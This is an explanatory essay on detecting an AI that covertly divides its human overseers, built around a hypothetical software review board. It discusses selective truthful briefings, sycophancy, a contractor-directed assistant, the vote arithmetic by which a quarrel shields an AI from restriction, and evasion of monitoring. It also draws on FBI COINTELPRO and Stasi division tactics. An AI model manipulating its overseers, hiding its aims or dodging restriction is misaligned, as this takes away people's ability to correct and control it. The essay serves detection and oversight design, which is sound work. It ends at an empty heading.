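# Detecting an AI that covertly steers conflict among the humans who oversee it

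## What counts as an AI covertly steering conflict among its overseers?

Covert steering of conflict is influence that raises, prolongs or redirects a dispute among people towards an end hidden from them. An AI system can do this when several people rely on it for advice, or when they read one another's words in versions it has drafted or summarised. This becomes a matter of AI safety when those people oversee the system, because overseers who distrust one another may fail to act on a warning that each would have taken seriously alone. An overseer is anyone who has authority to approve, restrict, correct or shut down an AI system, or whose review informs the use of that authority. This includes both a board member with a vote and the analyst whose test report the board reads before voting.

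The concept of covertly steering conflict comes from research on manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws the usual distinction between manipulation, which means influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion, which relies on honest argument that people can authentically endorse. According to the report, researchers disagree about where the line falls in practice. Researchers also tend to study one person talking to one chatbot. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, calls manipulation "fundamentally a dyadic phenomenon". But a dispute involves at least two people, so an AI can damage the relationship between them even when the messages each one receives look harmless.

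### The review board

A hypothetical company uses an AI system to maintain its software, and a five-member review board decides by majority vote whether to restrict the system. The members are a chair, an engineer, a lawyer, a security officer and a representative of the staff who work with the system. The system also summarises the board's meetings, drafts the members' messages to one another and advises each of them in private, including on how to handle the other four.

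Last month the system changed files outside its permitted area. The security officer wants to take away its write access, but the engineer blames a bad configuration file. The vote is in a week.

Ordinary office software can lead, by small steps, to a system assisting its own reviewers. People already use language models to draft and rephrase delicate business messages, as *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) notes, and email assistants are extending the habit. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a shared assistant whose users each have a private context. The assistant may see more than any one of them, and it has to decide what to disclose and to whom. On the board, the system has a record of what the lawyer thinks of the engineer, and the engineer has no such record.

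### The definition

An AI is covertly steering conflict among its overseers when three conditions all hold. First, its output causes a dispute among them to start, get worse, last longer or shift to a different person. Second, that effect serves a goal of the AI or of someone directing it. Third, the people in the dispute do not know about that goal.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, sort the notions of manipulation in the literature along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Harm is missing from the three conditions on purpose. Deciding which influence is harmful takes a value judgement, as Carroll and colleagues point out, and on a review board the judgement is especially awkward because disputes are often healthy. A security officer who objects loudly is doing the job. (An assistant that soothed the officer into dropping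 a sound objection would weaken oversight too, but that is ordinary manipulation of one person and falls outside the term.)

The condition about ends needs the most care, since nearly everything an assistant writes serves some end. The board has to determine whether *the change in the dispute* serves it. Carroll and colleagues describe a useful tool for this, the causal influence diagram, which maps the routes from a system's actions to whatever its training rewards. A system has an incentive to control some feature of the world when one of those routes runs through that feature. To check whether a route runs through the dispute, the board can ask whether the system, or whoever directs it, would have lost anything if the same messages had gone out and the reviewers had stayed on good terms.

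*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) treats concealment as a gap between stated intent, such as helping or informing, and hidden intent, such as steering someone to an outcome. The board may know that an AI wrote the summary without knowing what the summary is for. Some evidence suggests that concealment makes steering more effective. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Those who saw live disclosures of its tactics and incentives shifted their beliefs towards that objective 78% less than those who did not. Because the disclosures revealed the chatbot's methods as well as its motives, exposing the motives may not account for the whole reduction.

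### Four cases

**A truthful report of a colleague's error.** The engineer's report to the board lists two unauthorised changes. The lawyer asks the assistant to check, and it replies that the log lists twelve. The lawyer confronts the engineer, who feels ambushed, and the meeting goes badly. The assistant's answer changed the dispute, but this is not steering, because the answer served the purpose the lawyer had openly asked for. Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave gives the rule of thumb that influence is a red flag if the model would not be comfortable sharing it, or if it would upset the person who learned of it. The engineer may well resent the answer, but it has no concealed purpose. A detector that flagged such answers would teach assistants to keep errors from reviewers, which would harm oversight more than a bad meeting does.

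**Flattery for both sides.** That evening the engineer and the lawyer each privately ask the assistant whether they were out of line. It tells the engineer that the ambush was unfair and the lawyer that somebody had to speak up. This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, including that they are right in a quarrel. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out that studies measure sycophancy in very different ways, from agreement with false statements to approval of someone's conduct in a personal conflict.

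Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested something close to the board's case. They gave four chatbots 1,000 conflicts, each told once from each side, and asked whether the narrator was in the wrong. The consumer versions cleared both narrators in 21% (Gemini 3 Flash) to about 45% (ChatGPT-5.3) of pairs. The models had only two labels, so one that sincerely judged nobody to be at fault would also have cleared both narrators. These figures are therefore probably an upper limit on how often the models told each side what it wanted to hear in this test.

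This can happen without anyone intending it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company released in April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. Among other changes, the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Besides flattering people, the updated model ended up validating doubts and "fueling anger". The bias can also enter earlier. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that the human preference datasets used to train models reward sycophantic replies.

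The dispute on the board has worsened, and neither reviewer knows that the assistant also sided with the other. But this is not covert steering, because the assistant did not use the quarrel to achieve an end. Training rewarded replies that each user liked, and each reply would have earned approval whether or not the two reviewers ever spoke again.

The harm can still be the same. Someone who wanted the engineer and the lawyer at odds could have sent exactly those two replies. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that replies of that kind leave people surer they are right and less willing to make up. The case can also gradually become covert steering. If people consult the assistant more during a quarrel, and training rewards use, then training begins to reward the assistant for the quarrel itself, even though no one planned it.

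**An outsider's instruction to divide the team.** A contractor who would lose money if the board restricted the system secretly instructs it to keep the security officer and the lawyer on bad terms. The assistant complies and the two fall out. This case meets all three conditions. The definition requires only that the change serve somebody's end, so the AI needs no purpose of its own. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several bases for imputing intent to an AI: its designers, the product, the user, or the system's foreseeable effect. Foreseeable effect is closer to negligence, and it would include the flatterer, since developers can now foresee what flattery does. For detection, it seems better to separate negligence from purpose because they leave different evidence. An investigator can look for the text of an instruction. But hidden objectives can also emerge from training, as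 Smith and colleagues observe, and then there may be no such text.

**An assistant can covertly steer conflict using only true facts.** The security officer and the lawyer both lean towards a restriction and would probably agree on its wording if they compared notes. The assistant briefs each about the other. It tells the lawyer about the officer's jibe about legal box-ticking, but not about the officer's offer to compromise. It tells the officer about the lawyer's doubts, but not about the clause the lawyer has already drafted. Everything it says is accurate, but this fully counts as covert steering if the assistant chose those facts to stop the two from joining forces and told neither of them so.

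The literature does not treat accuracy as a defence either. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who mentions recent, real crashes to keep a friend off a plane. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) classes the selective omission of contrary evidence as "implicit deception". Anthropic rules out false impressions created through "technically true statements" or "selective emphasis", but gives Claude only a weak duty to volunteer information, which other considerations can outweigh. Keeping that duty weak is sensible because every summary leaves things out. But it means that a missing fact proves little by itself, and a line-by-line fact-check of the two briefings would find no errors in either.

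### Why effect and intent are separate questions

The flatterer and the contractor's assistant can leave the board in the same state, so an investigator who looks only at the damage cannot tell them apart. They need different remedies, because the flatterer needs retraining against sycophancy while the contractor's assistant has an intruder. But if the investigator looks only for a plan, they will clear the flatterer and leave the engineer and the lawyer in conflict.

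An attempt to steer conflict can also fail. If the officer and the lawyer happen to compare briefings over lunch and laugh about it, no dispute has changed, so the definition is not met. But the board has still learned something alarming about the system it is due to vote on, which a test based on outcomes alone would ignore. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act leans towards such a test. Akbulut and colleagues summarise it as prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

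Their own experiments are a reason to measure manipulation attempts separately from their effects. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, they recorded how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues and how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict these changes. Counting cues doesn't measure intent either, since a model can pick up a manipulative phrase by imitation. But if even visible attempts are a poor guide to effects, it is less reliable still to infer from a board damaged by conflict that its AI assistant was scheming.

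Of the two, intent is much harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, and they concede that nobody agrees on how to measure this. In one version they review, modelled on criminal law, the test is whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and stood to benefit. Another approach is to check whether the system adapts. If the officer and the lawyer start meeting without the assistant, and its briefings then change in a way that restores the distance between them, accident becomes a poor explanation.

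### Channels, and what a record of each would hold

The assistant can reach the board's disputes by five routes. A complete record would differ for each.

| Channel | What the AI controls | What a full record would hold |
|---|---|---|
| Private advice | Verdicts on colleagues, tone, suggested next steps | Each question and reply with its time and user, the background instructions in force, the documents consulted |
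| Drafts | Wording that the recipient takes for the sender's own | The sender's request, the AI's draft, the sender's edits, the message as sent |
| Summaries | What members learn of meetings and threads they did not follow | The transcript or thread, every version of the summary, who received which |
| Choice of what to pass on | Which facts and warnings reach whom, and when | Everything the system had in view, and what it delivered, delayed or dropped |
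| Posts under other identities | Apparently independent voices that praise or accuse a member | Account creation, logins and network traffic that tie the post to the system |

Drafts, summaries and the choice of what to pass on are forms of AI-mediated communication. In *AI-Mediated Communication* (2020), Hancock, Naaman and Levy defined the term to cover an agent that modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. *IMAGINE* (2022) objects that this definition covers only how a message is made and ignores how it is received. The objection matters for the board because much of the assistant's influence there lies in what people receive. The term therefore needs to cover any message between people that an AI drafts, edits, summarises, translates or selects. It excludes private advice, where the AI is openly the speaker, and posts under other identities, where the AI is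 the speaker but pretends to be someone else.

AI-written drafts can cause harm without any hostile purpose. *Stance Drift* (2026) gives an example of a message that agrees that "the use of AI should be abandoned" but expresses disagreement, even strong disagreement, after a chain of AI rewrites. The example doesn't establish how often this happens. On a board of five, one such reversal before a vote could set two allies against each other, and only a record of both the sender's request and the sent text would show where the meaning changed.

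Most logging handles omissions poorly. A log of outputs doesn't show the compromise offer that never reached the lawyer, so the record has to include what the system could see as well as what it sent. Such a record is unpleasant to keep because it contains each reviewer's candid opinion of the other four, and anyone with access could use it to divide the board as well as any AI could. The record is also of little use if the system under review can edit it.

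Two other kinds of evidence bear on intent, and each has a known weakness. The first is the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. If the assistant had written there that the officer and the lawyer must not compare notes, that would nearly settle the question of intent. Anthropic trains Claude with the aim that its visible reasoning reflect the reasoning that actually drives its behaviour, but a clean chain of thought proves innocence only to the extent that this training has succeeded. The second is a staged test, in which investigators give the assistant a mock board and an apparent chance to divide it unobserved. The weakness of such tests is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, right or wrong, that it is being tested. Dassanayake and colleagues warn that good behaviour in a test may be unreliable evidence if the system knows it is being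 evaluated.

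## When would a divided group of overseers help the AI?

The argument that an AI could gain by setting its overseers against one another has four premises:

1. A misaligned system gains when people restrict it less.
2. Restricting it takes several people acting together.
3. Disputes make people less able to act together.
4. Overseers are less likely to notice an AI stirring up a dispute than an AI lying about itself.

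The argument needs all four, and none of them holds everywhere.

### What the system gains

Dassanayake and colleagues define a misaligned system as one that autonomously pursues a goal contrary to that of its developers or users. A system might come out of training with such a goal because training didn't select against it, or because the system hid the goal to keep it from being changed. Restrictions tend to hinder almost any goal, so Dassanayake and colleagues expect a misaligned system inside an AI company to try to escape its restrictions. Employees are an obvious route because they still make the final decisions, and people in many roles talk to the system.

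The worst outcomes they describe begin with an employee who helps the system copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to an outside server, or with a long campaign that weakens the company's safety culture. Such a campaign could make hostile relations with regulators seem normal, and that hostility would itself divide the overseers. But their long list of manipulation techniques does not include setting employees against one another.

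One could object that this reasoning assumes the AI has a goal beyond its current task. An AI that aims only to finish today's job loses little if the review board removes its write access next week. The objection is weaker when someone like the contractor is directing the AI.

### Whether restriction takes more than one person

Division among overseers would help an AI when a decision needs several votes or signatures. In many organisations, though, a single person can stop a system. An on-call engineer, for example, can revoke its credentials even while on bad terms with the organisation's lawyer.

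It also fits some of the work that comes before a decision. One person has to notice the changed files, and another has to take the report seriously enough to put it on the agenda. If those two people are quarreling, the matter may never reach the person with the power to act.

### How a third party profits from a quarrel

The classic account of why disputes help an outsider is *The Number of Members as Determining the Sociological Form of the Group*, by the German sociologist Georg Simmel (1902). He called a third party who profits from a quarrel between two others the *tertius gaudens*, the rejoicing third. In one version, the third party does nothing and benefits because the quarrel ties up forces that would otherwise be used against it. In *divide et impera*, or divide and rule, the third party starts the quarrel on purpose. The simplest form needs no quarrel. The third party only prevents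 a union that the other two have not yet attempted, as the assistant did when it kept the security officer and the lawyer from comparing notes.

An AI can benefit from a quarrel it had no part in, so an investigator can't treat that benefit as evidence that the AI did anything.

A weak third party can profit too. Simmel observed that when majorities decide and the two sides are nearly equal, a very small addition settles the outcome, which is why minor parliamentary parties can set harsh terms for their support. The board's assistant has no vote, but if four members split two against two, it only has to sway the fifth to decide the outcome.

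The third party loses its advantage when the other two unite, but the advantage can also shrink while they remain divided. Simmel's example is the English trades that went on strike over which of them had the right to do a certain piece of work. The employer could threaten each trade with hiring the other. The proposed remedy was to fix a standard wage for each kind of work, which would stop the employer from using the rivalry to push wages down even if the trades still disliked each other. The review board could similarly agree in advance that any change outside the permitted area suspends write access. The suspension would then apply even if the engineer and the security officer disagreed about the configuration file.

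### Why cooperation is easy to break

In *Divide and Conquer*, Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009) argue that the maxim covers several mechanisms, which they classify using two standard games. In both, cooperation between the players would harm a third party, who can sabotage their communication, pay bribes or impose penalties.

The first game is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the other will cooperate goes after a hare. Sponsoring a motion on the review board has the same structure. Suppose the security officer values a successful restriction at 10, would lose 5 in standing by sponsoring a motion that failed, and believes the lawyer's support will decide the outcome. Sponsoring the motion is then worthwhile if the officer thinks the lawyer is more than one-third likely to support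 it. An assistant could therefore prevent the motion by pushing the officer's confidence in the lawyer below one-third, without improving the officer's opinion of the system.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better in any single round by defecting, and cooperation survives because each expects the other to cooperate in return later. Careful review can pose a similar problem, since each overseer would rather someone else read the logs. If an engineer on the team believes the lawyer has stopped reading them, the engineer may stop too.

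Both games depend on what people believe about each other. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) uses models from international relations to separate these beliefs. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, and misperception comes from seeing the adversary's actions imperfectly. Misunderstanding concerns beliefs about beliefs, such as what the other side thinks of one's own intentions. An assistant that writes summaries can affect all three. If it shortens the engineer's question until it reads like an accusation, the lawyer misperceives the engineer, and the engineer will probably misunderstand the lawyer's angry reply. Conflict can spiral in the paper's repeated model, so if a board behaves at all like two wary states, one distorted summary could do lasting damage.

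A divider with resources can also use threats and rewards. *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004) models how rulers who loot their countries stay in power when the citizens could depose them by cooperating. The ruler threatens to punish whoever proposes a challenge and promises to reward those whose support the challenge would need. The paper attributes the strategy's success partly to weak institutions. The board's assistant can be more useful to some members than to others, though it can't tax anyone.

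Dealing with people separately can be enough to exploit them, even if they don't dislike each other. Spier and Che's *Exploiting Plaintiffs through Settlement* models a defendant who makes simultaneous take-it-or-leave-it offers to several plaintiffs when going to court has fixed costs. The plaintiffs settle for less than their claims are jointly worth, and the problem gets worse as their number grows. If the result carries over to AI oversight, adding reviewers to a board is a poor defence when each of them deals with the system in private.

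Disputes among overseers may not always weaken joint action. Reviewers who distrust one another may check one another's claims more carefully, and so read the logs more closely than friends would. Even when disputes do weaken joint action, the AI that causes them may not gain. In a working paper described on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Brenton Kenkel models a conqueror who demands tribute from a population of several groups. Kenkel disputes the usual view that the conqueror gains when the groups fight each other. An AI could face a similar problem because it depends on the company for computing power and maintenance, and a board too divided to restrict the AI may also be too divided to renew its budget.

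### A model of disunity in the face of AI

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) applies the theory to people whose livelihoods AI threatens. The opponent in its model is a movement of people and firms working for unchecked AI deployment, not an AI system. These people and firms face a "pro-human movement" that includes artists who have already lost income and members of other professions who don't yet feel threatened.

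The pro-human side has m parts and its opponent has n. They fight a series of battles, and a side loses the conflict when its losses exceed its wins by its number of parts. The pro-human side wins each battle with probability 1/(1 + r), where r = sm/n and s is the opponent's strength relative to the pro-human side's. Splitting up makes each part weaker, but the opponent then has to win more battles. The pro-human side's chance of winning the conflict is (1 − rᵐ)/(1 − rᵐ⁺ⁿ), or m/(m + n) if r = 1.

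Against an opponent with ten parts and a strength of 4, the formula gives a united pro-human side a 60% chance of winning, compared with 39% if it is split in two and about 0.1% if it is split in five. But against an opponent with a strength of only 0.5, the united side wins 95% of the time and the side split in five wins 99.9%. Park and Tegmark's main result is therefore that complete unity is best when the opponent is strong enough.

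They then ask when people would choose to unite. Uniting requires an up-front sacrifice from each member and everyone's consent, so a single member can block it. Against the strong opponent above, going from two parts to one raises the chance of winning by about 21 percentage points. A member who weighs only personal gains and losses will agree if winning is worth at least 4.7 times that sacrifice. People therefore hold out if they care little about the future, underestimate the harm or expect to benefit from the other side's victory. They also hold out if they think the cause is hopeless or already safe, since in either case uniting seems to change nothing. A divider can exploit this without provoking a quarrel, because reassuring some members may be enough to stop them from helping the rest.

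Park and Tegmark support the model with examples that range from Napoleon's Italian campaign to anti-litter advertising backed by the packaging industry. The examples illustrate the model more than they test it. Park and Tegmark also quote AI-industry leaders whose statements could weaken solidarity, but concede that the quotations don't prove an intent to divide anyone. The model fits a review board only loosely, because a board doesn't fight a sequence of battles and, under majority voting, no single member can veto joint action.

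### What a quarrel does to the board's vote

Suppose that each of the five board members independently favours restriction with probability 0.8, and that restriction needs three votes. The restriction then passes 94% of the time. If a quarrel makes two members abstain and the rule still requires three votes, all three remaining members have to vote for restriction. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, even though nobody has changed their mind about the system.

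Two members who accuse each other of bias might well abstain, and so might bystanders. Simmel thought that the most intelligent members of a group were especially inclined to stay neutral, because they could see merit on both sides, and that this often left the decision to more prejudiced people.

With the default reversed, the system may be deployed only if three members vote for it. Each member now favours deployment with probability 0.2. If everyone votes, approval passes 5.8% of the time. The same quarrel now hurts the system by lowering that figure to 0.8%, because all three remaining members would have to be in favour.

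The table shows how often the system ends up restricted, or never deployed, under these two rules and two others.

| Decision rule | All five vote | Two abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction needs three votes | 94.2% | 51.2% |
| Restriction needs a majority of the votes cast | 94.2% | 89.6% |
| Any one member can restrict | 99.97% | 99.2% |
| Deployment needs three votes | 94.2% | 99.2% |

The decision rule determines whether division weakens oversight. Most of the damage in the first row comes from a fixed threshold that counts an absent member as a vote for leaving the system alone. Absences have this effect on the review board because the system already has write access and the board is voting on whether to remove it. If the access lapsed every month unless three members renewed it, a feud would be bad for the system. But that rule would sometimes shut down a useful system because two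 people had fallen out, and it would give a competitor who wanted the system gone a reason to start the feud.

The same company may require agreement both to approve a system's launch and to restrict it later. Division among the overseers could then block the launch, but after launch it would help the system avoid restrictions. An investigator who suspects steering should therefore check which decision was pending. Before a vote to grant the system something, the suspicious behaviour might be an unusual effort to keep everyone happy.

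The calculation also assumes that the members decide independently, which is doubtful when they all read summaries by the same assistant. In the extreme case where all five always agree, restriction passes 80% of the time whether or not two abstain. In that case the system gains nothing from a quarrel, and the shared summary is what needs protecting.

### Whether a quarrel is safer for the AI than a lie

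If the assistant lied to the board about how many files it had changed, anyone could catch the lie by checking the log. But its selective briefings to the officer and the lawyer contain no such lie. Dassanayake and colleagues argue that persuasion and selective omission may often look like helpful assistance, and that an attack spread over many small interactions can evade monitoring designed to catch single anomalies. A dispute is also easy to explain innocently, because colleagues often fall out.

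Quarrels attract scrutiny. A chair who notices that two members have stopped speaking to each other may ask what each of them heard, and their messages from the assistant would together give it away. Stirring up a quarrel probably also takes longer than telling a lie. Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 30 messages and that each has an independent 2% chance of making somebody suspicious. The chance that at least one does is 45%, which is worse for the AI than a single lie with a 30% chance of discovery. At 1% per message, the total falls to 26% and the quarrel becomes safer. Dassanayake and colleagues give reasons to expect a low risk per message, but whether a quarrel is safer than a lie also depends on how many messages it takes. Discovery could badly set back the AI, because the officer and the lawyer would likely reconcile quickly if they learned that their assistant had set them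 against each other.

A system able to do this may also have easier routes. Dassanayake and colleagues describe misaligned systems that bribe or blackmail employees, or convince them that the system deserves moral consideration and therefore more freedom. On a board that needs three votes to restrict, an abstention helps the AI as much as a vote against. Persuading two members that the configuration file was to blame would therefore also cut the chance of restriction to 51%, and persuading one would cut it to 82%. A slanted summary that lowered every member's probability of favouring restriction from 0.8 to 0.5 would cut the chance to 50%. These routes have a drawback for the AI, because bribes and threats usually have to be made explicit, and claims about the configuration file concern what the reviewers are already checking.

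The easiest way for an AI to use conflict is probably to let an existing quarrel continue. If the engineer and the security officer nearly agreed in a meeting on what caused the unauthorised changes, the assistant could leave this out of the summary. Doing so to protect its write access would count as covert steering, and would take one omission instead of thirty messages. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect an AI to prolong existing quarrels than to start new ones.

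## How did police and intelligence services turn groups against themselves?

Police and intelligence services that tried to divide a group have usually exploited a quarrel it already had. They learned of the quarrel from informants or wiretaps, added to it under a false name or through an agent inside the group, and left the members to do most of the damage. Such an agent is one kind of provocateur, a covert agent who pushes a group into damaging acts or internal disputes.

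The best-documented campaign is COINTELPRO, a series of secret FBI programmes from 1956 to 1971. They targeted the Communist Party, the Socialist Workers Party, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups, the student and antiwar "New Left", and black organisations ranging from armed militants to Martin Luther King's nonviolent Southern Christian Leadership Conference. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff study for the Senate's investigation of the intelligence agencies, draws on more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents. It counts 3,247 proposed actions, of which the FBI approved 2,370. About 28% of the effort, or some 660 approved actions, was meant to set a group's members against one another or turn possible allies into enemies.

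By mid-1969 the FBI's programme against black organisations was concentrating on the Black Panther Party, a militant group based in Oakland, California. A companion study, the Church Committee's *The FBI's Covert Action Program to Destroy the Black Panther Party*, reports that 233 of the 295 actions the FBI authorised in the programme targeted the Panthers.

### The letter to the Blackstone Rangers

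In December 1968 the Panthers wanted the support of the Blackstone Rangers, a heavily armed Chicago gang, but the gang's leader, Jeff Fort, was resisting. The FBI's Chicago office knew that someone had been disparaging Fort's commitment to black people, and that Fort had promised to "take care of" those responsible but did not know who they were. The office proposed sending him an anonymous letter naming two Panther leaders as the people responsible.

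About two days later a Ranger reportedly shot a Panther, and that evening around thirty Panthers went to the gang's headquarters. Fort had his men parade their guns, then sat down with the Panther leaders Fred Hampton and Bobby Rush to discuss a merger. Each side wanted the other to join it. According to an FBI informant, Hampton said they couldn't let "the man" keep the two groups apart. A second meeting ended in an argument, and the next day Fort and Hampton exchanged ultimatums by telephone.

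The Chicago office then proposed a stronger letter, in which the FBI would pose as a black stranger and falsely warn Fort that the Panthers' leaders had put out a contract on his life. The office hoped Fort would "take retaliatory action". It considered sending the Panthers a matching letter but decided against it, mainly because it thought they were less prone to violence than the Rangers. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI's director, approved the letter to Fort on 30 January 1969. The committee's staff found no evidence linking the letter to later clashes between the two groups.

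### Cartoons sent in a rival's name

The Panthers were already in a dangerous feud with US, a black nationalist organisation in southern California led by Ron Karenga, when the FBI began to exploit it. In November 1968 Hoover told fourteen field offices to submit "imaginative and hard-hitting" measures to take advantage of the feud. In January 1969 US members killed two Panthers at the University of California, Los Angeles. A month later the San Diego office asked permission to mail cartoons that mocked the Panthers and appeared to come from US. The first went out in March to five Panthers and two underground newspapers, and the Panthers thought it was an attack by US.

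Then the feud in San Diego began to cool. The local Panther leader promised that his members would hold no grudge over the killings. On the day the San Diego office learned of this promise, it asked for permission to send three more cartoons. A week later, after learning that the two groups were meeting to talk out their differences, it mailed the cartoons.

On 4 April the Panthers chased US members out of a park, and US members broke into a Panther class and roughed up a woman. The office attributed both clashes to the cartoons. US members killed another Panther in May and one more in August, after which the office considered drawing a new cartoon to keep the rift going.

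The most telling part of this sequence is the timing, because the cartoons came just as the rivals were making peace. Someone who saw only the cartoons could have blamed a rude rival, but the timing gave reason to ask who wanted the peace to fail. An investigator could look for the same pattern on the review board by checking whether the assistant's briefings became more negative whenever two members began to reconcile.

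The FBI also considered provoking a fight by giving one group accurate information about another, without a forged cartoon or false accusation. In May 1970 its Los Angeles office reported that local Panthers were too afraid of US to be drawn into a fight. The office planned to tell US when and where the Panthers would be active, so that the two organisations "might be brought together".

### The Newton and Cleaver split

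In March 1970, Huey Newton was in prison in California and Eldridge Cleaver was in exile in Algeria, so the two best-known Black Panthers could not easily speak to each other. The FBI sent Cleaver an anonymous letter alleging that the party's leaders in California were undermining him. Cleaver assumed it came from Connie Matthews, the party's representative in Scandinavia, and expelled three of the party's international representatives.

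The FBI used the identity that Cleaver had supplied. It wrote to the party's chief of staff in Oakland as Matthews, suggesting that Cleaver was losing his grip, and told its man in Paris to post the letter when Matthews was passing through. The Panthers compared the two letters. Some suspected the FBI or the CIA, but others suspected fellow members in Europe, and that became the main suspicion.

Newton left prison in August, and in December the party held a convention that went badly. The FBI responded by sending Newton and Cleaver letters from many invented critics, including a student at Columbia University and several white revolutionaries. These critics were sock puppets, fake identities that one author controls and presents as independent people. The FBI's Los Angeles office had suggested that enough complaints might lead Cleaver to question Newton's leadership openly. It also observed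 that the "distance and lack of personal contact" between the two men offered an opportunity.

Some letters were convincing because the FBI was listening to the party's telephones. In one anonymous letter, it warned Newton's brother that Cleaver's followers planned to kill him. The brother told Newton that the letter was too specific to have come from outside the party, and Newton was sure that the party had an informer. The wiretap therefore made the forgery credible and cast suspicion on loyal members.

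Newton had meanwhile expelled or disciplined several prominent members. On 26 February 1971 Cleaver criticised the expulsions on television and called for the chief of staff's removal. Newton then expelled him and the party's whole section in Algiers. A month later FBI headquarters judged the two men's differences irreconcilable and told two offices to find new targets. It suggested targeting officials who had just declared their loyalty to Newton in the party newspaper, reasoning that people who needed to do so must already be under some suspicion. Cleaver's wife, Kathleen, later told the committee that "we did not know who to believe about what".

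### False informers and an invented faction

In all of its COINTELPRO programmes, the FBI used bad-jacketing, which means spreading false suspicion that a loyal member of a group is an informer or a wrongdoer. One target was a San Diego man who advised people on the military draft. By coincidence, he had been present when agents arrested one draft violator and had visited a communal lodging shortly before they arrested another. A real informant remarked at a meeting that this was "strange". Checking the story would not have cleared the man, because both events had happened. The field office reported that his colleagues ostracised him completely after the remark.

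The FBI also exploited disputes over doctrine. In the early 1960s, communists everywhere were arguing about whether to follow Moscow or Beijing. In 1962 Herbert Stallings, an FBI agent in Chicago, invented a secret pro-Chinese faction inside the American Communist Party, later called the Ad Hoc Committee for a Marxist-Leninist Party. The faction's bulletin denounced the party's leaders as sell-outs to Soviet moderation. *The FBI's Maoist Faction*, on History News Network, reconstructs the faction's history from FBI files. An FBI personnel report, quoted in History News Network's *The Missing Chapter in the History of America's Sixties Radicals*, describes the general purpose as making the party believe it contained a pro-Chinese faction.

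Some members then acted as if they had found one. In January 1964 the FBI estimated that the party had lost about 25 people through expulsions, resignations and boycotts of meetings. The FBI also attacked the party from the opposite side. For at least two years it sent out newsletters under the name of another fictitious body, the Committee for Expansion of Socialist Thought in America, criticising the party from what the Church Committee calls the "Marxist right".

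The Ad Hoc Committee outlived COINTELPRO by several years, and it seems to have provided at least one informant with a radical background. Don Wright joined the Revolutionary Union, a Maoist group, in 1970 and quickly rose to its four-person leadership. The group sent him to negotiate the formation of a joint party with black, Puerto Rican and Asian-American organisations. In those talks, Wright argued that revolutionaries of different nationalities should stay independent. The Ad Hoc Committee took much the same position in a letter to a left-wing newspaper, and the coalition collapsed. Wright's link to the Ad Hoc Committee is partly an inference, since the FBI has said that it destroyed his file. Many sincere activists also shared his view.

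### Zersetzung

In East Germany the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, wrote formal procedures for this kind of work, which it called *Zersetzung*, usually translated as "decomposition". By the mid-1970s the government wanted international recognition and was under closer Western observation. *Zersetzung* (2025), by the LAkD, the Brandenburg state office that deals with the legacy of the dictatorship, explains that the government did not intend to stop persecuting dissidents but wanted the persecution to look less public and less brutal. Directive 1/76, issued in January 1976, instructed officers to provoke, exploit and intensify "contradictions" or differences among hostile forces in order to fragment, paralyse, disorganise and isolate them. A translated passage in German History in Documents and Images shows that the directive emphasised prevention, with officers expected to act before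 opponents could have any effect.

A case normally began with information about a suspected offence. According to the Stasi-Mediathek's introduction to *Richtlinie 1/76 zur Bearbeitung Operativer Vorgänge*, the Stasi then asked about the person's family, friends and colleagues and drew up a plan of measures. Officers charted who was close to whom and recorded weaknesses such as a damaged reputation, drinking or trouble at work. Much of this information came from unofficial collaborators, ordinary citizens who reported on people they knew and could also carry out the plan. The measures therefore often reached the person through a friend or workmate, and sometimes through an employer or another state-controlled institution.

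The directive's methods included discrediting people by mixing true, verifiable facts with false claims that were believable and impossible to refute. Officers could also arrange failures at work, encourage mutual suspicion, or separate members of a group by having them assigned to distant workplaces. An extract in BStU's *Vertiefung Methoden der Stasi*, teaching material from the former Stasi archive, also lists committing deliberate indiscretions, pretending that the Stasi's own measures had been exposed, and summoning people to government offices for believable or unbelievable reasons.

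The last of these is easy to overlook because nobody has to say anything false about the target. When the authorities call a dissident in for an interview with no plausible purpose, the dissident has to explain it to friends afterwards, and an honest explanation may sound evasive. The friends then have to decide whether to keep sharing plans with the dissident.

Directive 1/76 instructed officers to adapt the methods creatively to each case. A list of known tactics would have missed some operations and flagged many ordinary misfortunes, since people in any country lose jobs and fall out with friends. Officers turned such events into an operation by using the personal file, which recorded which misfortune would matter to whom. The file was also evidence that someone had planned the misfortune.

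### Malinovsky and the Russian Social Democrats

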